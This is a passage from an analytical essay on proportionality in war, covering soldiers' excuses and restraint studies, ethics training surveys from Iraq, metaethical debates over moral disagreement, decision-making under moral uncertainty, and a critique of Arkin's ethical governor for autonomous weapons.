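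The same excuses could affect how an officer planning an air strike applies the earlier test, *wH* > *kA*. If she plays down the consequences, she lowers *H*, the expected harm. If she persuades herself that the end justifies the means, she raises *A*, the military advantage. Dehumanising the victims lowers *w*, the weight she gives to their lives. If she decides that her general is responsible, she may never apply the test at all. Someone who saw only her decision could not tell whether she was making excuses or sincerely held a more permissive view.

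Excuses also become harder to abandon over time. If the soldier stops at the third house, he has to admit he was wrong at the first two. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard cite the psychologist Ervin Staub, who found that groups gradually come to see as normal what they once thought inconceivable. They add that teaching the law can backfire with fighters who have already begun to justify their excesses, which is a reason to teach it before deployment.

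They concluded that armies should rely on training, strict orders and punishment, and should present the rules as law, not as morality. They argued that a soldier in a tight hierarchy has too little moral independence for appeals to his conscience to work reliably. He can also stretch a value such as compassion to excuse an illegal act, but that doesn't make the act legal.

### Why the ICRC turned to identity and informal norms

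Fourteen years later, the ICRC published a second study, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which gives more importance to values. Terry and McQuinn agree that training and discipline matter, but argue that soldiers show restraint more durably when it becomes part of who they are. A soldier who thinks "we don't do that" has a reason to hold back even if no officer will find out.

The emphasis changed partly because wars had changed. The ICRC counted fewer than 30 non-international armed conflicts in 2001 and more than 70 in 2016. Many of the groups fighting in them had no firm chain of command through which to pass down orders or punish disobedience. Even in conventional armies, patrols fighting insurgents often worked far from their headquarters.

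There was also evidence that formal rules could fail in disciplined armies. Between 1971 and 2009, Australia held eleven formal investigations into the hazing of recruits and other abuse in its military, but new cases kept appearing. The official rules forbade the abuse, but the soldiers' unwritten rules allowed it and discouraged reporting it.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard looked mainly for the causes of violations, while Terry and McQuinn, in the second study, looked for cases in which fighters could have used more violence and held back. For that study's chapter on conventional armies, the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. The threat of punishment under military law influenced them, especially officers, but informal norms and "army values" influenced them more.

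In one experiment, Bell asked Australian soldiers to advise their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area. The attack would probably kill civilians. Some participants received no further information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack illegal, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. The legal and ethical opinions each affected officers more than other ranks, and officers' support for the attack fell most when they received both.

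In another experiment, Bell varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of a soldier's comrades held a given view of a similar operation. Comrades' opinions could move soldiers in both armies towards restraint, but increasing the share who favoured restraint had less additional effect once it reached half. If this carries over to the field, an army doesn't have to persuade every member of a platoon to encourage restraint.

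The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Like the soldier in the village, Bell's soldiers were conforming to their group, but their group encouraged restraint. Terry and McQuinn object that the earlier view of soldiers as lacking moral independence conflicts with the law, which does not accept "I was only following orders" as a defence. This objection is weak because the law can hold people responsible for giving in to pressure that most of them find very hard to resist.

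Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of food and sleep during a week-long exercise, then tried to involve them in simulated unlawful acts. Many went along and were shocked when they later heard or saw recordings of what they had done. Their shock suggests that they still accepted the rules but failed to follow them when they were hungry and tired.

Neither ICRC study shows how much each influence matters in actual combat. Kaplan and Bell, who both contributed to the second study, acknowledge in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* that it was not a fully controlled analysis. The soldiers in the experiments were also giving advice about an imaginary attack, and their answers had no consequences for them.

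An order can help create an informal norm. Ellis describes how Colonel David Perkins saw one of his soldiers take a few packs of cigarettes from an abandoned stall in Baghdad, shortly after the city fell in 2003. Perkins sent word down the chain of command for the soldier to put them back. He did not punish the soldier, but the story spread, and months later the company commander told Perkins that the incident had set the company's ethical tone for the rest of the deployment.

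### The combatant's trilemma

The soldier gave up very little by returning the cigarettes, but protecting civilians often requires much more sacrifice. A combatant wants to protect civilians, keep his own side's soldiers safe and gain a military advantage, but may be able to achieve only two of the three. Bell (2022) calls this the "combatant's trilemma" in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*.

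Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* gives the example of an enemy outpost beside a civilian house. An air strike would destroy the outpost without risking any soldiers, but could kill the civilians. Sending in troops would take the outpost and protect the civilians, but endanger the troops. Doing nothing would keep the troops and civilians safe for now, but leave the outpost in enemy hands.

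Bell used dilemmas like this to study whether training changes what officers are willing to give up. According to the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), he surveyed 1,126 trainee officers in the US Army, some at the start of their training and others at the end. They came from three programmes that teach the same norms of restraint: the four-year military academy at West Point, part-time courses at civilian universities, and a three-month officer school. Based on training hours, Bell classed West Point's instruction in the law of war as intensive and the other two programmes' as less intensive.

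First-year cadets at West Point and the universities held fairly similar views. Bell found that training could change cadets' preferences, but that it may take intensive training to make them favour protecting civilians over protecting their own troops. This makes sense, since a cadet can memorise the rule of proportionality quickly but may need much longer to accept that following it could get people he knows killed.

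This comparison can't isolate the effect of legal training, because West Point differs from a part-time course in many other ways, and people who choose a military academy may respond differently to the same lesson. Terry and McQuinn report evidence from actual wars that supports the same conclusion. Bell's comparison, which was not a randomised experiment either, found that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan used less violence against civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint, even after accounting for the officers' ability as combat leaders.

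The trilemma also shows why we can't treat every choice that puts civilians at risk as a moral lapse. A cadet who orders the air strike may have forgotten the family next door. Or he may have considered them and decided, like one side in the dispute over force protection, that his own soldiers' lives come first. Training that persuades him to send in troops instead would correct an oversight in the first case, but in the second it would move him to the other side of an unresolved moral dispute.

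### Ninety minutes of training in Iraq

In the best-known attempt to reduce misconduct during a war, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command because misconduct figures had not improved between 2006 and 2007. Warner and colleagues studied the effect on one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, soldiers watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed them in small groups with their own leaders, who followed a script. Each level of command taught the level below it, so soldiers heard what was expected of them from the people they would fight under.

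The researchers used the 2007 survey as the baseline. Three to four months after the training, they gave the same questions to 500 randomly selected soldiers from the same brigade, and 421 agreed to answer.

| Soldiers who said they … | Before (397 people) | After (421 people) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
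| insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |
| faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |

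These are large changes for such a short course, but even afterwards, more than a third of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. If 5% of the whole brigade still damaged property needlessly, that would be about 175 soldiers in three months.

The study had no comparison group, because the general wanted everyone trained. The surveys were anonymous and sampled different soldiers, so the researchers could not track individuals. Something besides the training may also have changed between the two surveys. Warner and colleagues argue that misconduct should have become more common without the training, because soldiers in the second survey had experienced more combat and spent longer in Iraq.

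Their own figures cast doubt on this argument. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment. In the first survey, three to four months into it, 50% of soldiers had come under attack or ambush. In the second, about seven months later, 51% had. If the samples were comparable, very few soldiers had come under attack for the first time in those seven months, so the later period may have been calmer. The second survey's questions about misconduct covered only the previous three months, and a calmer period could have reduced misconduct without any training. The army's 2007 report also found that unethical behaviour decreased in the last four months of a deployment, and the second survey took place close to that stage.

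Another problem is that soldiers reported their own behaviour. The training told them which behaviour their leaders wanted, so some may have given more acceptable answers without behaving any better. Warner and colleagues consider this unlikely because the survey was anonymous and took place months later. Soldiers also reported witnessing less mistreatment, which supports this view because people have less reason to hide what others did. The training may also have made soldiers stricter about what counts as unnecessary, in which case the true improvement was larger than the reported one. The training probably helped, but we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

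Warner and colleagues also examined which soldiers in the second survey had mistreated people or property. Screening positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was not associated with higher odds of mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat exposure and other differences (odds ratio 1.0). Before that adjustment, soldiers who screened positive had about 4.2 times the odds of other soldiers, but they had also seen more combat. Each extra point on the 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7%. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base scored about 11 points higher than the others, which would roughly double their odds (1.07¹¹ ≈ 2.1).

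This finding counts against the stereotype of the traumatised veteran who turns violent, but only 28 soldiers in the second survey admitted mistreatment, and just eight of them screened positive for PTSD. With so few cases, PTSD could still have a moderate effect. Combat exposure may matter for more than one reason. Soldiers who see more fighting lose more friends, but they also enter more houses and meet more civilians, so they have more opportunities to mistreat someone.

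### Which differences training can reduce

The clearest failures are acts that soldiers themselves call unnecessary. A soldier who admits that he kicked someone for no good reason isn't interpreting the rules differently. The same is true of the Australian cadets who gave in when they were exhausted, and of soldiers who didn't know how to respond. Better training, clear orders and comrades who object can reduce such failures, although the evidence from Iraq doesn't show by how much.

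Support for torture is harder to classify. American army rules forbade any physical contact during questioning, so a soldier who tortured a prisoner would have broken them. But a soldier who says that torture should be allowed may be rejecting the rule rather than excusing himself from it. Support for torture to save a comrade fell by 11.5 percentage points after training, which may mean that some soldiers changed their minds, but it doesn't show that their self-control improved.

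The pressures that lead a soldier to smash furniture probably explain little of the large differences between officers' casualty limits in the 2019 experiment, where one officer would accept 30 civilian deaths and another 200. Nobody in the experiment was under fire or avenging a friend. Intensive training might bring those limits closer together, as it seems to shift cadets' preferences in the trilemma. But an army could use the same methods to teach all its officers a limit of 30 or 200, and their agreement would not show that the army had chosen the right limit.

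Asking people again when they are rested, safe and well informed can help show whether they failed to apply their own standards or hold different ones. An officer who approved a strike in anger but would now refuse it probably failed to apply her own standard, while one who would approve it again for reasons she can defend probably disagrees with those who would refuse. This test becomes less reliable the longer people have been making excuses. A soldier who told himself during the war that the villagers deserved to be harmed may sincerely believe so years later, and a survey would then record his old excuse as a moral opinion.

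## Does disagreement show that there is no correct standard?

Two rested, well-informed and sincere officers can still disagree. Suppose that Adams and Baker took part in the headquarters experiment. To destroy the enemy's general staff, Adams would accept up to 200 civilian deaths (the 75th percentile of the officers' limits) and Baker up to 30 (the 25th percentile). If the attack would kill 100 civilians, Adams would order it and Baker would refuse.

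Philosophers disagree about whether one of the two officers must be wrong. The question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If "this attack is wrong" is true or false in that way, one of the officers is mistaken. The philosopher John Mackie held that there are no moral facts, partly because people disagree about morality.

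### Mackie's argument

Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of someone who argues that there is no objective truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks thought it permissible and we think it wrong. This doesn't follow, because the Greeks may have been wrong.

Mackie's argument, from 1977, is more careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), philosophers commonly read it as an inference to the best explanation, roughly as follows:

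1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that moral views reflect people's ways of life, not that people perceive objective values and mostly perceive them badly.
3. So we have reason to believe that there are no objective values.

Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thought they do so because their evidence is inadequate, so he did not conclude that scientific questions have no correct answer. He thought moral disagreement was different. People approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* explains that this view is appealing because it is hard to believe that one culture has access to the moral facts about marriage and another lacks it.

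If Adams is American and Baker is Israeli, Mackie's explanation fits their disagreement fairly well, since nationality made a large difference in the experiment. But officers within each army also disagreed widely, and to explain that, "ways of life" would have to include something narrower than nationality, such as politics or upbringing.

The step from premise 2 to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Most people learned from a teacher that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the belief is true. Adams's limit may likewise be correct even if she picked it up from her army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. It shows at most that we can explain the disagreement without them.

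We need another premise to reach Mackie's conclusion. One candidate is Gilbert Harman's claim that we should not posit moral facts unless we need them to explain something we observe. Another is David Wiggins's idea that people would converge on a truth under favourable circumstances. If he is right, lasting disagreement among people in a good position to judge is evidence that there is no truth for them to find.

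### What realists say about the two officers

Realists reply that Adams and Baker are not in a good enough position to judge. Many moral disputes depend on beliefs about ordinary facts. People who disagree about the death penalty, for example, often disagree about its effects. Adams and Baker had to guess how losing its general staff would affect country B, because the experiment did not specify this. Adams may think that the loss would paralyse the country for a month, while Baker thinks that it would have a new general staff by the weekend.

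Self-interest and bias can also distort moral judgement. Thomas Nagel suggested that people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. An officer who has approved many such attacks has a motive to find a high limit plausible. The lawyers in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* responded both to the facts and to their own politics, as a realist would expect from biased people trying to find a right answer.

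David Brink adds that most people have not reflected systematically on their moral views. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, a method in which we compare our principles with our judgements about cases and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Baker might notice that he would accept 30 deaths for a much less valuable target, and raise his limit for the headquarters. Adams might imagine her own country's civilians living beside the target, as Kremnitzer proposed, and lower her own limit.

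These influences could explain much of the disagreement, but this is partly a prediction, since nobody has removed them and seen the limits converge. Derek Parfit thought people could still hope for agreement because they have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a short time.

Enoch describes realism as the view that there are some objective moral truths. This does not require every moral question to have an answer, so a realist can hold that bombing a school to frighten the parents is objectively wrong while admitting that nothing settles whether the limit for the headquarters is 30 or 200.

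Realists also point to moral questions on which people have come to agree, such as slavery. Statman similarly told the Israel Democracy Institute that when armies kill civilians intentionally, "everyone knows that's murder". Mackie's approach can also explain this agreement, because every army benefits if its enemies spare its people. So neither agreement nor disagreement shows whether realism is true.

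### Disagreement under ideal conditions

Realists have more trouble with disagreement that would persist even if everyone were informed, unbiased and reflective. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) argue that there is a plausible example in the United States. They rely on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why white southerners commit certain kinds of violence more often than white northerners.

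Cohen and Nisbett's explanation is a "culture of honour" in the South, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early European settlers there were descended from herders, for example in Scotland. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so a reputation for violent retaliation helped to protect it. Doris and Plakias think it unreasonable to attribute the resulting moral difference to ignorance of the facts or to any other obvious distortion, since Southerners know what an insult is and what harm a punch does.

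Adams and Baker could differ in a similar way. Perhaps Adams grew up believing that a country disgraces itself if it does not hit back at an invader, so she values the attack for more than its military results. Better intelligence about the general staff would not change that.

Doris and Plakias present their conclusion as tentative, with good reason. The herders' norm was useful because it deterred thieves. A southerner who has no cattle but still approves of violent retaliation might give up that view if he thought about where it came from. Critics such as Simon Fitzpatrick object that the evidence doesn't show what southerners and northerners would think after applying reflective equilibrium competently. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a doctoral dissertation, replies that the method probably would not lead people to agree. It adds that if people would agree only in idealised conditions,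 realists have not shown that anyone in real conditions can know the moral facts.

The dispute is hard to settle because philosophers do not agree on what the ideal conditions are. *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, a lecture on these studies, argues that disagreement would persist under ideal conditions but concedes that much depends on what those conditions are. Philosophers disagree about the role of emotion, for example. If Baker's limit is low because he once helped dig children out of a bombed building, some would say his horror distorts his judgment, and others would say it helps him see what 100 deaths mean. Until we know which view is right, we can't tell whether an ideal judge would be more like Baker or more like Adams.

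Some philosophers appeal instead to disagreement among moral philosophers, who have had time to reflect and know each other's arguments. In *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, Singh objects that the same reasoning would make anti-realism false, since philosophers also disagree about whether realism is true. This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks expert disagreement is sufficient on its own to refute realism, but anti-realists can still treat such disagreement as one piece of evidence among several.

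### Both officers right by their own standards

Harman thought that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral framework, and did not conclude from moral disagreement that they are all false. He compared moral truth to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Similarly, the attack on the headquarters may be permissible relative to Adams's framework and wrong relative to Baker's, but neither permissible nor wrong independently of a framework.

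Even if relativism is true, Adams can act wrongly. She can misapply her own standards, for instance by failing to count the people in the cellar, and anyone who shares those standards can correct her. Relativism also does not require tolerance, so Baker could be a relativist and still try to stop the attack. *How to be a relativist* defends an "intolerant" form, in which we are sometimes entitled to hold people to norms that do not bind them.

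A common objection to relativism is that it turns real disagreements into misunderstandings. If Adams means "my standards permit this attack" and Baker means "mine don't", both statements are true, so they don't contradict each other. Relativists can answer that the officers' disagreement is a conflict of aims, not of beliefs. Adams wants the aircraft to take off, Baker wants it to stay on the ground, and they can't both get their way. This does seem like a real disagreement, although Baker probably also thinks that Adams is mistaken.

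Harman also supported relativism with the principle that we should interpret people, within limits, so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. This would favour taking Adams and Baker to mean different things by "excessive". Dogramaci (2021) criticises this argument and defends common-sense realism. It would also be odd to interpret these two officers this way, since both think they are applying the same rule, which their armies teach in much the same terms.

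A further difficulty for relativism is that the people most affected by the attack, the residents of the district beside the headquarters, are unlikely to share Adams's standards. On Harman's view, the attack is permissible relative to her framework and wrong relative to theirs, and there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. A relativist may accept that result, but the rule of proportionality is supposed to protect civilians on the other side, who have no say in which framework an attacker uses.

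### A vague rule and a permissible range

Adams and Baker may both be right for a less radical reason. "Excessive" could be vague, as "tall" is. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres isn't, but no exact height divides the two. If proportionality works like this, the attack is clearly acceptable at two deaths and clearly excessive at 100,000, but no answer is uniquely correct for some range in between. Some realists, including Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau, allow that some questions have no objectively correct answer, either because a moral term is vague or because the values involved have no common measure. Civilian lives and damage to a general staff plausibly have no common measure.

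Van Baarda, writing about the war in Gaza, complains that neither military ethics nor humanitarian law has defined proportionality precisely enough. On the view just described, no precise definition would be uniquely correct. Lawyers could still choose a number within the range, as legislators do when they set a voting age.

Which attacks Adams and Baker may order depends on what "no uniquely correct answer" means. Suppose the range runs from 30 to 200 deaths. If every attack within it is permissible, Baker would do nothing wrong by ordering the attack that kills 100 civilians. The moral limit is then 200, and Baker's limit of 30 is a personal preference for restraint. But if it is indeterminate whether such an attack is permissible, Adams can't claim that she was entitled to order it, only that nobody can prove she wasn't. An army that wants to be sure of acting permissibly would then have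 to stay below 30.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the idea that vagueness explains moral disagreement. If a question had no correct answer, competent people would presumably notice and avoid forming confident views about it. Yet people disagree most fiercely about questions on which they are very confident, such as whether abortion is wrong.

The objection is weaker against the headquarters experiment, because we don't know how confident the participants were. Those who named a limit could give only one number. If every officer thought anything from 30 to 200 was defensible and picked a figure from that range, the results would look much like a serious disagreement. A follow-up experiment could test this by asking Baker whether Adams's limit is unreasonable or merely different from his own.

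The rule itself may also be flawed. *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* argues that the proportionality criterion in the law of armed conflict is incoherent. If so, experts could disagree because the legal question makes no sense as it stands. There might still be an answer to the moral question of whether the good an attack does can justify the deaths it causes.

### Advice from experts who do not agree

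De Wijze and colleagues doubt that such experts can give practical guidance, but this doubt does not require them to assume anti-realism. Even if the correct limit were exactly 80, a commander who heard 50 from one expert and 500 from another would have no way of knowing which was closer.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath defends a principle that supports this kind of argument. She holds that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are. Adams has no obvious reason to think Baker is the worse judge, so by McGrath's principle neither of them knows whether the attack is permissible.

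McGrath applies her principle only where expert opinion is fairly evenly divided, because she does not treat someone with a highly unusual view as an equal. How far the principle undermines military experts therefore depends on the expected number of deaths. The officers who gave limits for the headquarters were split about evenly over an attack that killed 50 people, but nearly all would presumably agree about one that killed two or a million. A commander can still get useful advice about those attacks, although she probably needs it less.

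De Wijze and colleagues suggest looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character and judgement instead of rules or adding up harms and benefits. A virtuous officer would be just, compassionate and brave, and would have the practical wisdom to see what matters in each case. She would check the cellar a second time and would not treat an approved limit of 20 deaths as an allowance to use up. She might also accept more risk to her own soldiers to spare a family. Many armed forces already teach virtues alongside rules, partly because a soldier who only follows rules may stop noticing what he is doing to people.

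Virtue ethics explains well what is wrong with an officer who never asks whether an attack is excessive. It helps less with Adams and Baker, who may both be just, compassionate and brave. If two virtuous officers can set limits of 200 and 30, the theory gives commanders no further guidance. If they can't, Adams or Baker lacks practical wisdom, but we would need to know roughly where the right limit lies to tell which.

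Disagreement also isn't enough to show that academics and officers lack expertise. De Wijze and colleagues found that both groups were sensitive to a target's value, which suggests that they have some limited expertise. A commander could learn from them which targets justify more deaths, but not how many deaths a given target justifies.

Experts also have little chance to learn the right level, if there is one. A doctor who misjudges a dose sees how the patient responds. An officer who allows 100 deaths may learn later that the attack failed or that 150 people died, but she never gets a result showing that her limit was too high. So we would expect experts' answers to vary widely if the question had no single answer, but also if it had one that nobody could learn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does count against the idea that training had taught the experts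 what the number is.

### Deciding while unsure

An officer called Clark has heard both Adams and Baker, thinks either might be right, and has to decide today. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose treating moral uncertainty much as we treat uncertainty about facts. Clark first gives each moral view a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how confident she is in it. On each view, every option also has a level of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, Clark multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in that view, then adds up the results. She chooses the option with the highest total. This method is called maximising expected choiceworthiness.

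Suppose that Clark has a credence of 0.6 in Adams's view and 0.4 in Baker's. Both views value the destruction of the headquarters at 60 points, and holding fire at 0. Adams's view subtracts 0.3 points for each civilian death, so the attack stops being worthwhile at 200 deaths. Baker's view subtracts 2 points, so it stops being worthwhile at 30. With 100 deaths, the attack scores 60 − 30 = 30 on Adams's view and 60 − 200 = −140 on Baker's, which forbids it. Its expected choiceworthiness is

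(0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × −140) = −38.

Clark should therefore hold fire, even though she thinks the attack is probably permissible. Holding fire loses 30 points if Adams is right, but attacking loses 140 if Baker is right. Clark would have to be more than 82% confident in Adams's view for attacking to have the higher expected score.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the simpler rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible, because it ignores how much is at stake on each view. Under that rule, attacking would be the right choice here. They also argue that treating moral and factual uncertainty differently would be strange, since people often can't tell which kind they have. For example, Clark may be unsure whether a civilian technician in the headquarters is a legitimate target, but not know whether her doubt is about what he does there or about whether that work makes him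 liable to attack. It seems she should be able to weigh that doubt without first finding out which kind it is.

The most serious objection is that different moral views may have no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of killing one person to save fifty. A rights-based theory forbids it and utilitarianism requires it, but there seems to be no way to tell which theory treats the choice as more important.

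Clark has the same problem, even though Adams and Baker seem to be weighing the same things. Their limits show only how each trades civilian deaths against the headquarters. In the calculation, we assumed that Adams and Baker value the headquarters equally but differ about how bad a death is. We could equally assume that both officers subtract 1 point for each death, and that the headquarters is worth 200 points to Adams and 30 to Baker. The attack then scores 100 on Adams's view and −70 on Baker's, so its expected choiceworthiness is (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × −70) = 32. Clark should now attack, although the officers' limits and her confidence in each of them are unchanged.

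The choice of scale matters less if Clark can compromise. Suppose a smaller bomb would achieve half the military advantage and kill 10 civilians.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness if the views agree about the headquarters | Expected choiceworthiness if the views agree about a civilian death |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | −38 | 32 |
| Smaller bomb | 20.2 | 56 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

The smaller bomb is best on both scales. Adams would consider it slightly worse than the original attack and Baker would consider it much better, so Clark gives up little by choosing it. But officers sometimes have no such option.

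MacAskill and colleagues propose adjusting the scores of views without a common scale so that each view's scores vary by the same amount across the options. If Clark can only attack or hold fire, this gives both views equal stakes, so she always follows the view she finds more probable. She would attack, as she would under the simpler rule that MacAskill and colleagues rejected for ignoring the stakes.

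Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Some participants in the experiment would permit an attack only if it endangered no civilians. If Clark has 1% credence in that view and treats a violation as infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of the attack is minus infinity, however confident she is in Adams. If she also has 1% credence in an absolute duty to defend her country, holding fire is infinitely bad too, and the method gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues note that infinite values cause the same trouble when people are uncertain only about facts. They suggest that we could instead treat an absolute prohibition as a ranking of the options that doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The 1% view would then have only a small influence on Clark's decision, but she would be ignoring its central claim that no military advantage could make up for the civilian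 deaths.

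## Would a machine that follows one fixed standard do better?

Clark has two standards to choose between, but she isn't under fire. Soldiers who break the rules are often frightened, angry or exhausted, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that fear, anger and exhaustion need not affect machines. He asks only that an autonomous weapon break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, not that it behave perfectly, and he is convinced that engineers can eventually build such a weapon.

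### Six advantages over soldiers

Arkin begins his case with evidence that soldiers behave badly. Besides the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, he cites a study of Americans who fought in Vietnam. In that study, all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants. The figures combine witnesses and participants, so they don't show how many men took part in the killing. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, even after training. His conclusion seems too pessimistic if the ethics training in Iraq worked even half as well as the surveys suggest.

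He gives six reasons why a robot might do better. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can have sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It has no anger or fear. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, it can monitor the soldiers around it and report their misconduct, which might make them behave better.

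The first reason is persuasive because it doesn't depend on a robot judging anything well. It also bears on the dispute about force protection, because if the division commander outside the town could send robots instead of infantry, she could spare the civilians without deciding whose lives come first. But she would need robots that can fight from house to house, and an army willing to lose them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, hold that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own existence, but admit there is no guarantee anyone would build it that way.

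Lack of emotion is a more doubtful advantage. Arkin mentions an American army study from the Second World War, in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have disputed the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, that reluctance must protect some civilians too. A machine without anger would also lack pity, so its makers would have to replace whatever restraint pity provides.

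### How the ethical governor works

In 2006 Arkin proposed to the US Army Research Office a project on the ethics of armed robots. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he received $300,000 over three years. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes one result, a program called an ethical governor, named after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. A separate program, the behavioural controller, chooses the robot's next action. Whenever the controller chooses to fire, the governor checks the command before it reaches the weapon, then allows it, replaces it with an acceptable alternative or blocks it.

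Programmers give the governor its rules as constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. It records which law or order it comes from, describes the rule in words for the human operator, and contains a logical formula that the computer can evaluate. One prohibition describes a rule against attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. Its formula is

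TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark,

which is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The translation has changed the rule. The description prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the formula prohibits attacks near it, and somebody had to decide how near is too near.

The governor turns data from sensors, maps and intelligence into statements of the same kind, for example that the target is close to a hospital. It then makes four checks:

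1. The robot's certainty about what the target is, λ, must reach a threshold, τ, which people set before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the attack.
3. At least one obligation must be true, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in the area.
4. The governor must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within the level accepted for that target.

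If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the prohibitions, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations, *h* the expected harm of the option found and *L* the highest harm accepted, the governor permits the attack only if

λ ≥ τ, no *F* is true, at least one *O* is true, and *h* ≤ *L*.

It makes these checks only while there is military necessity and a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

The third check makes the governor stricter than the law. A human pilot may attack any lawful target her orders allow, but Arkin and colleagues require that an attack be obligatory, not just permissible. Before the mission, the operator must read every obligation and tick a box to accept it, so that somebody is clearly responsible. "Obligation" here means little more than an order, because an instruction to attack convoys doesn't become a moral duty when someone programs it into a robot.

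The fourth check follows Michael Walzer's view that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tests every release point, discarding any that would violate a prohibition. For the others, it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and keeps the point with the least "carnage". If the carnage would still be too great for the target's importance, it repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

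This search falls short of Walzer's principle because it stops at the most effective weapon whose harm is acceptable. If a large bomb meets that test, the governor never tries the small missile that might have killed nobody. A higher *L* can therefore lead to more deaths even when the robot would also have attacked at a lower *L*.

### A taxi beside a convoy

The governor looks up the acceptable harm in a table. Each target has a rating for military necessity from 1 to 5, and the table lists how much collateral damage each rating allows. Arkin's team invented the values for its demonstration.

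| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

In the first test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. Targets in the area were rated 2. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It classed this as low damage and allowed the attack.

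If someone had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the governor would have rejected that bomb. It would then have tried the drone's Hellfire missiles, which in the demonstration had a 20% chance of destroying a convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. So whether the people in the taxi survived could depend on a rating that someone entered before the drone took off.

In the earlier notation, the rating stands for *A*, the military advantage, and the estimate of carnage for *H*, the expected harm. The table takes the place of *k*/*w*, the coefficient that the headquarters experiment was meant to get from experts. The governor can't supply that coefficient either, because it only applies the table it is given. If Adams and Baker each filled in the table according to their own views, the governor would attack at 100 deaths with Adams's table and hold fire with Baker's. The bottom row permits high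 damage, so unless "high" has an upper limit, no civilian death toll would count as excessive for the most important targets.

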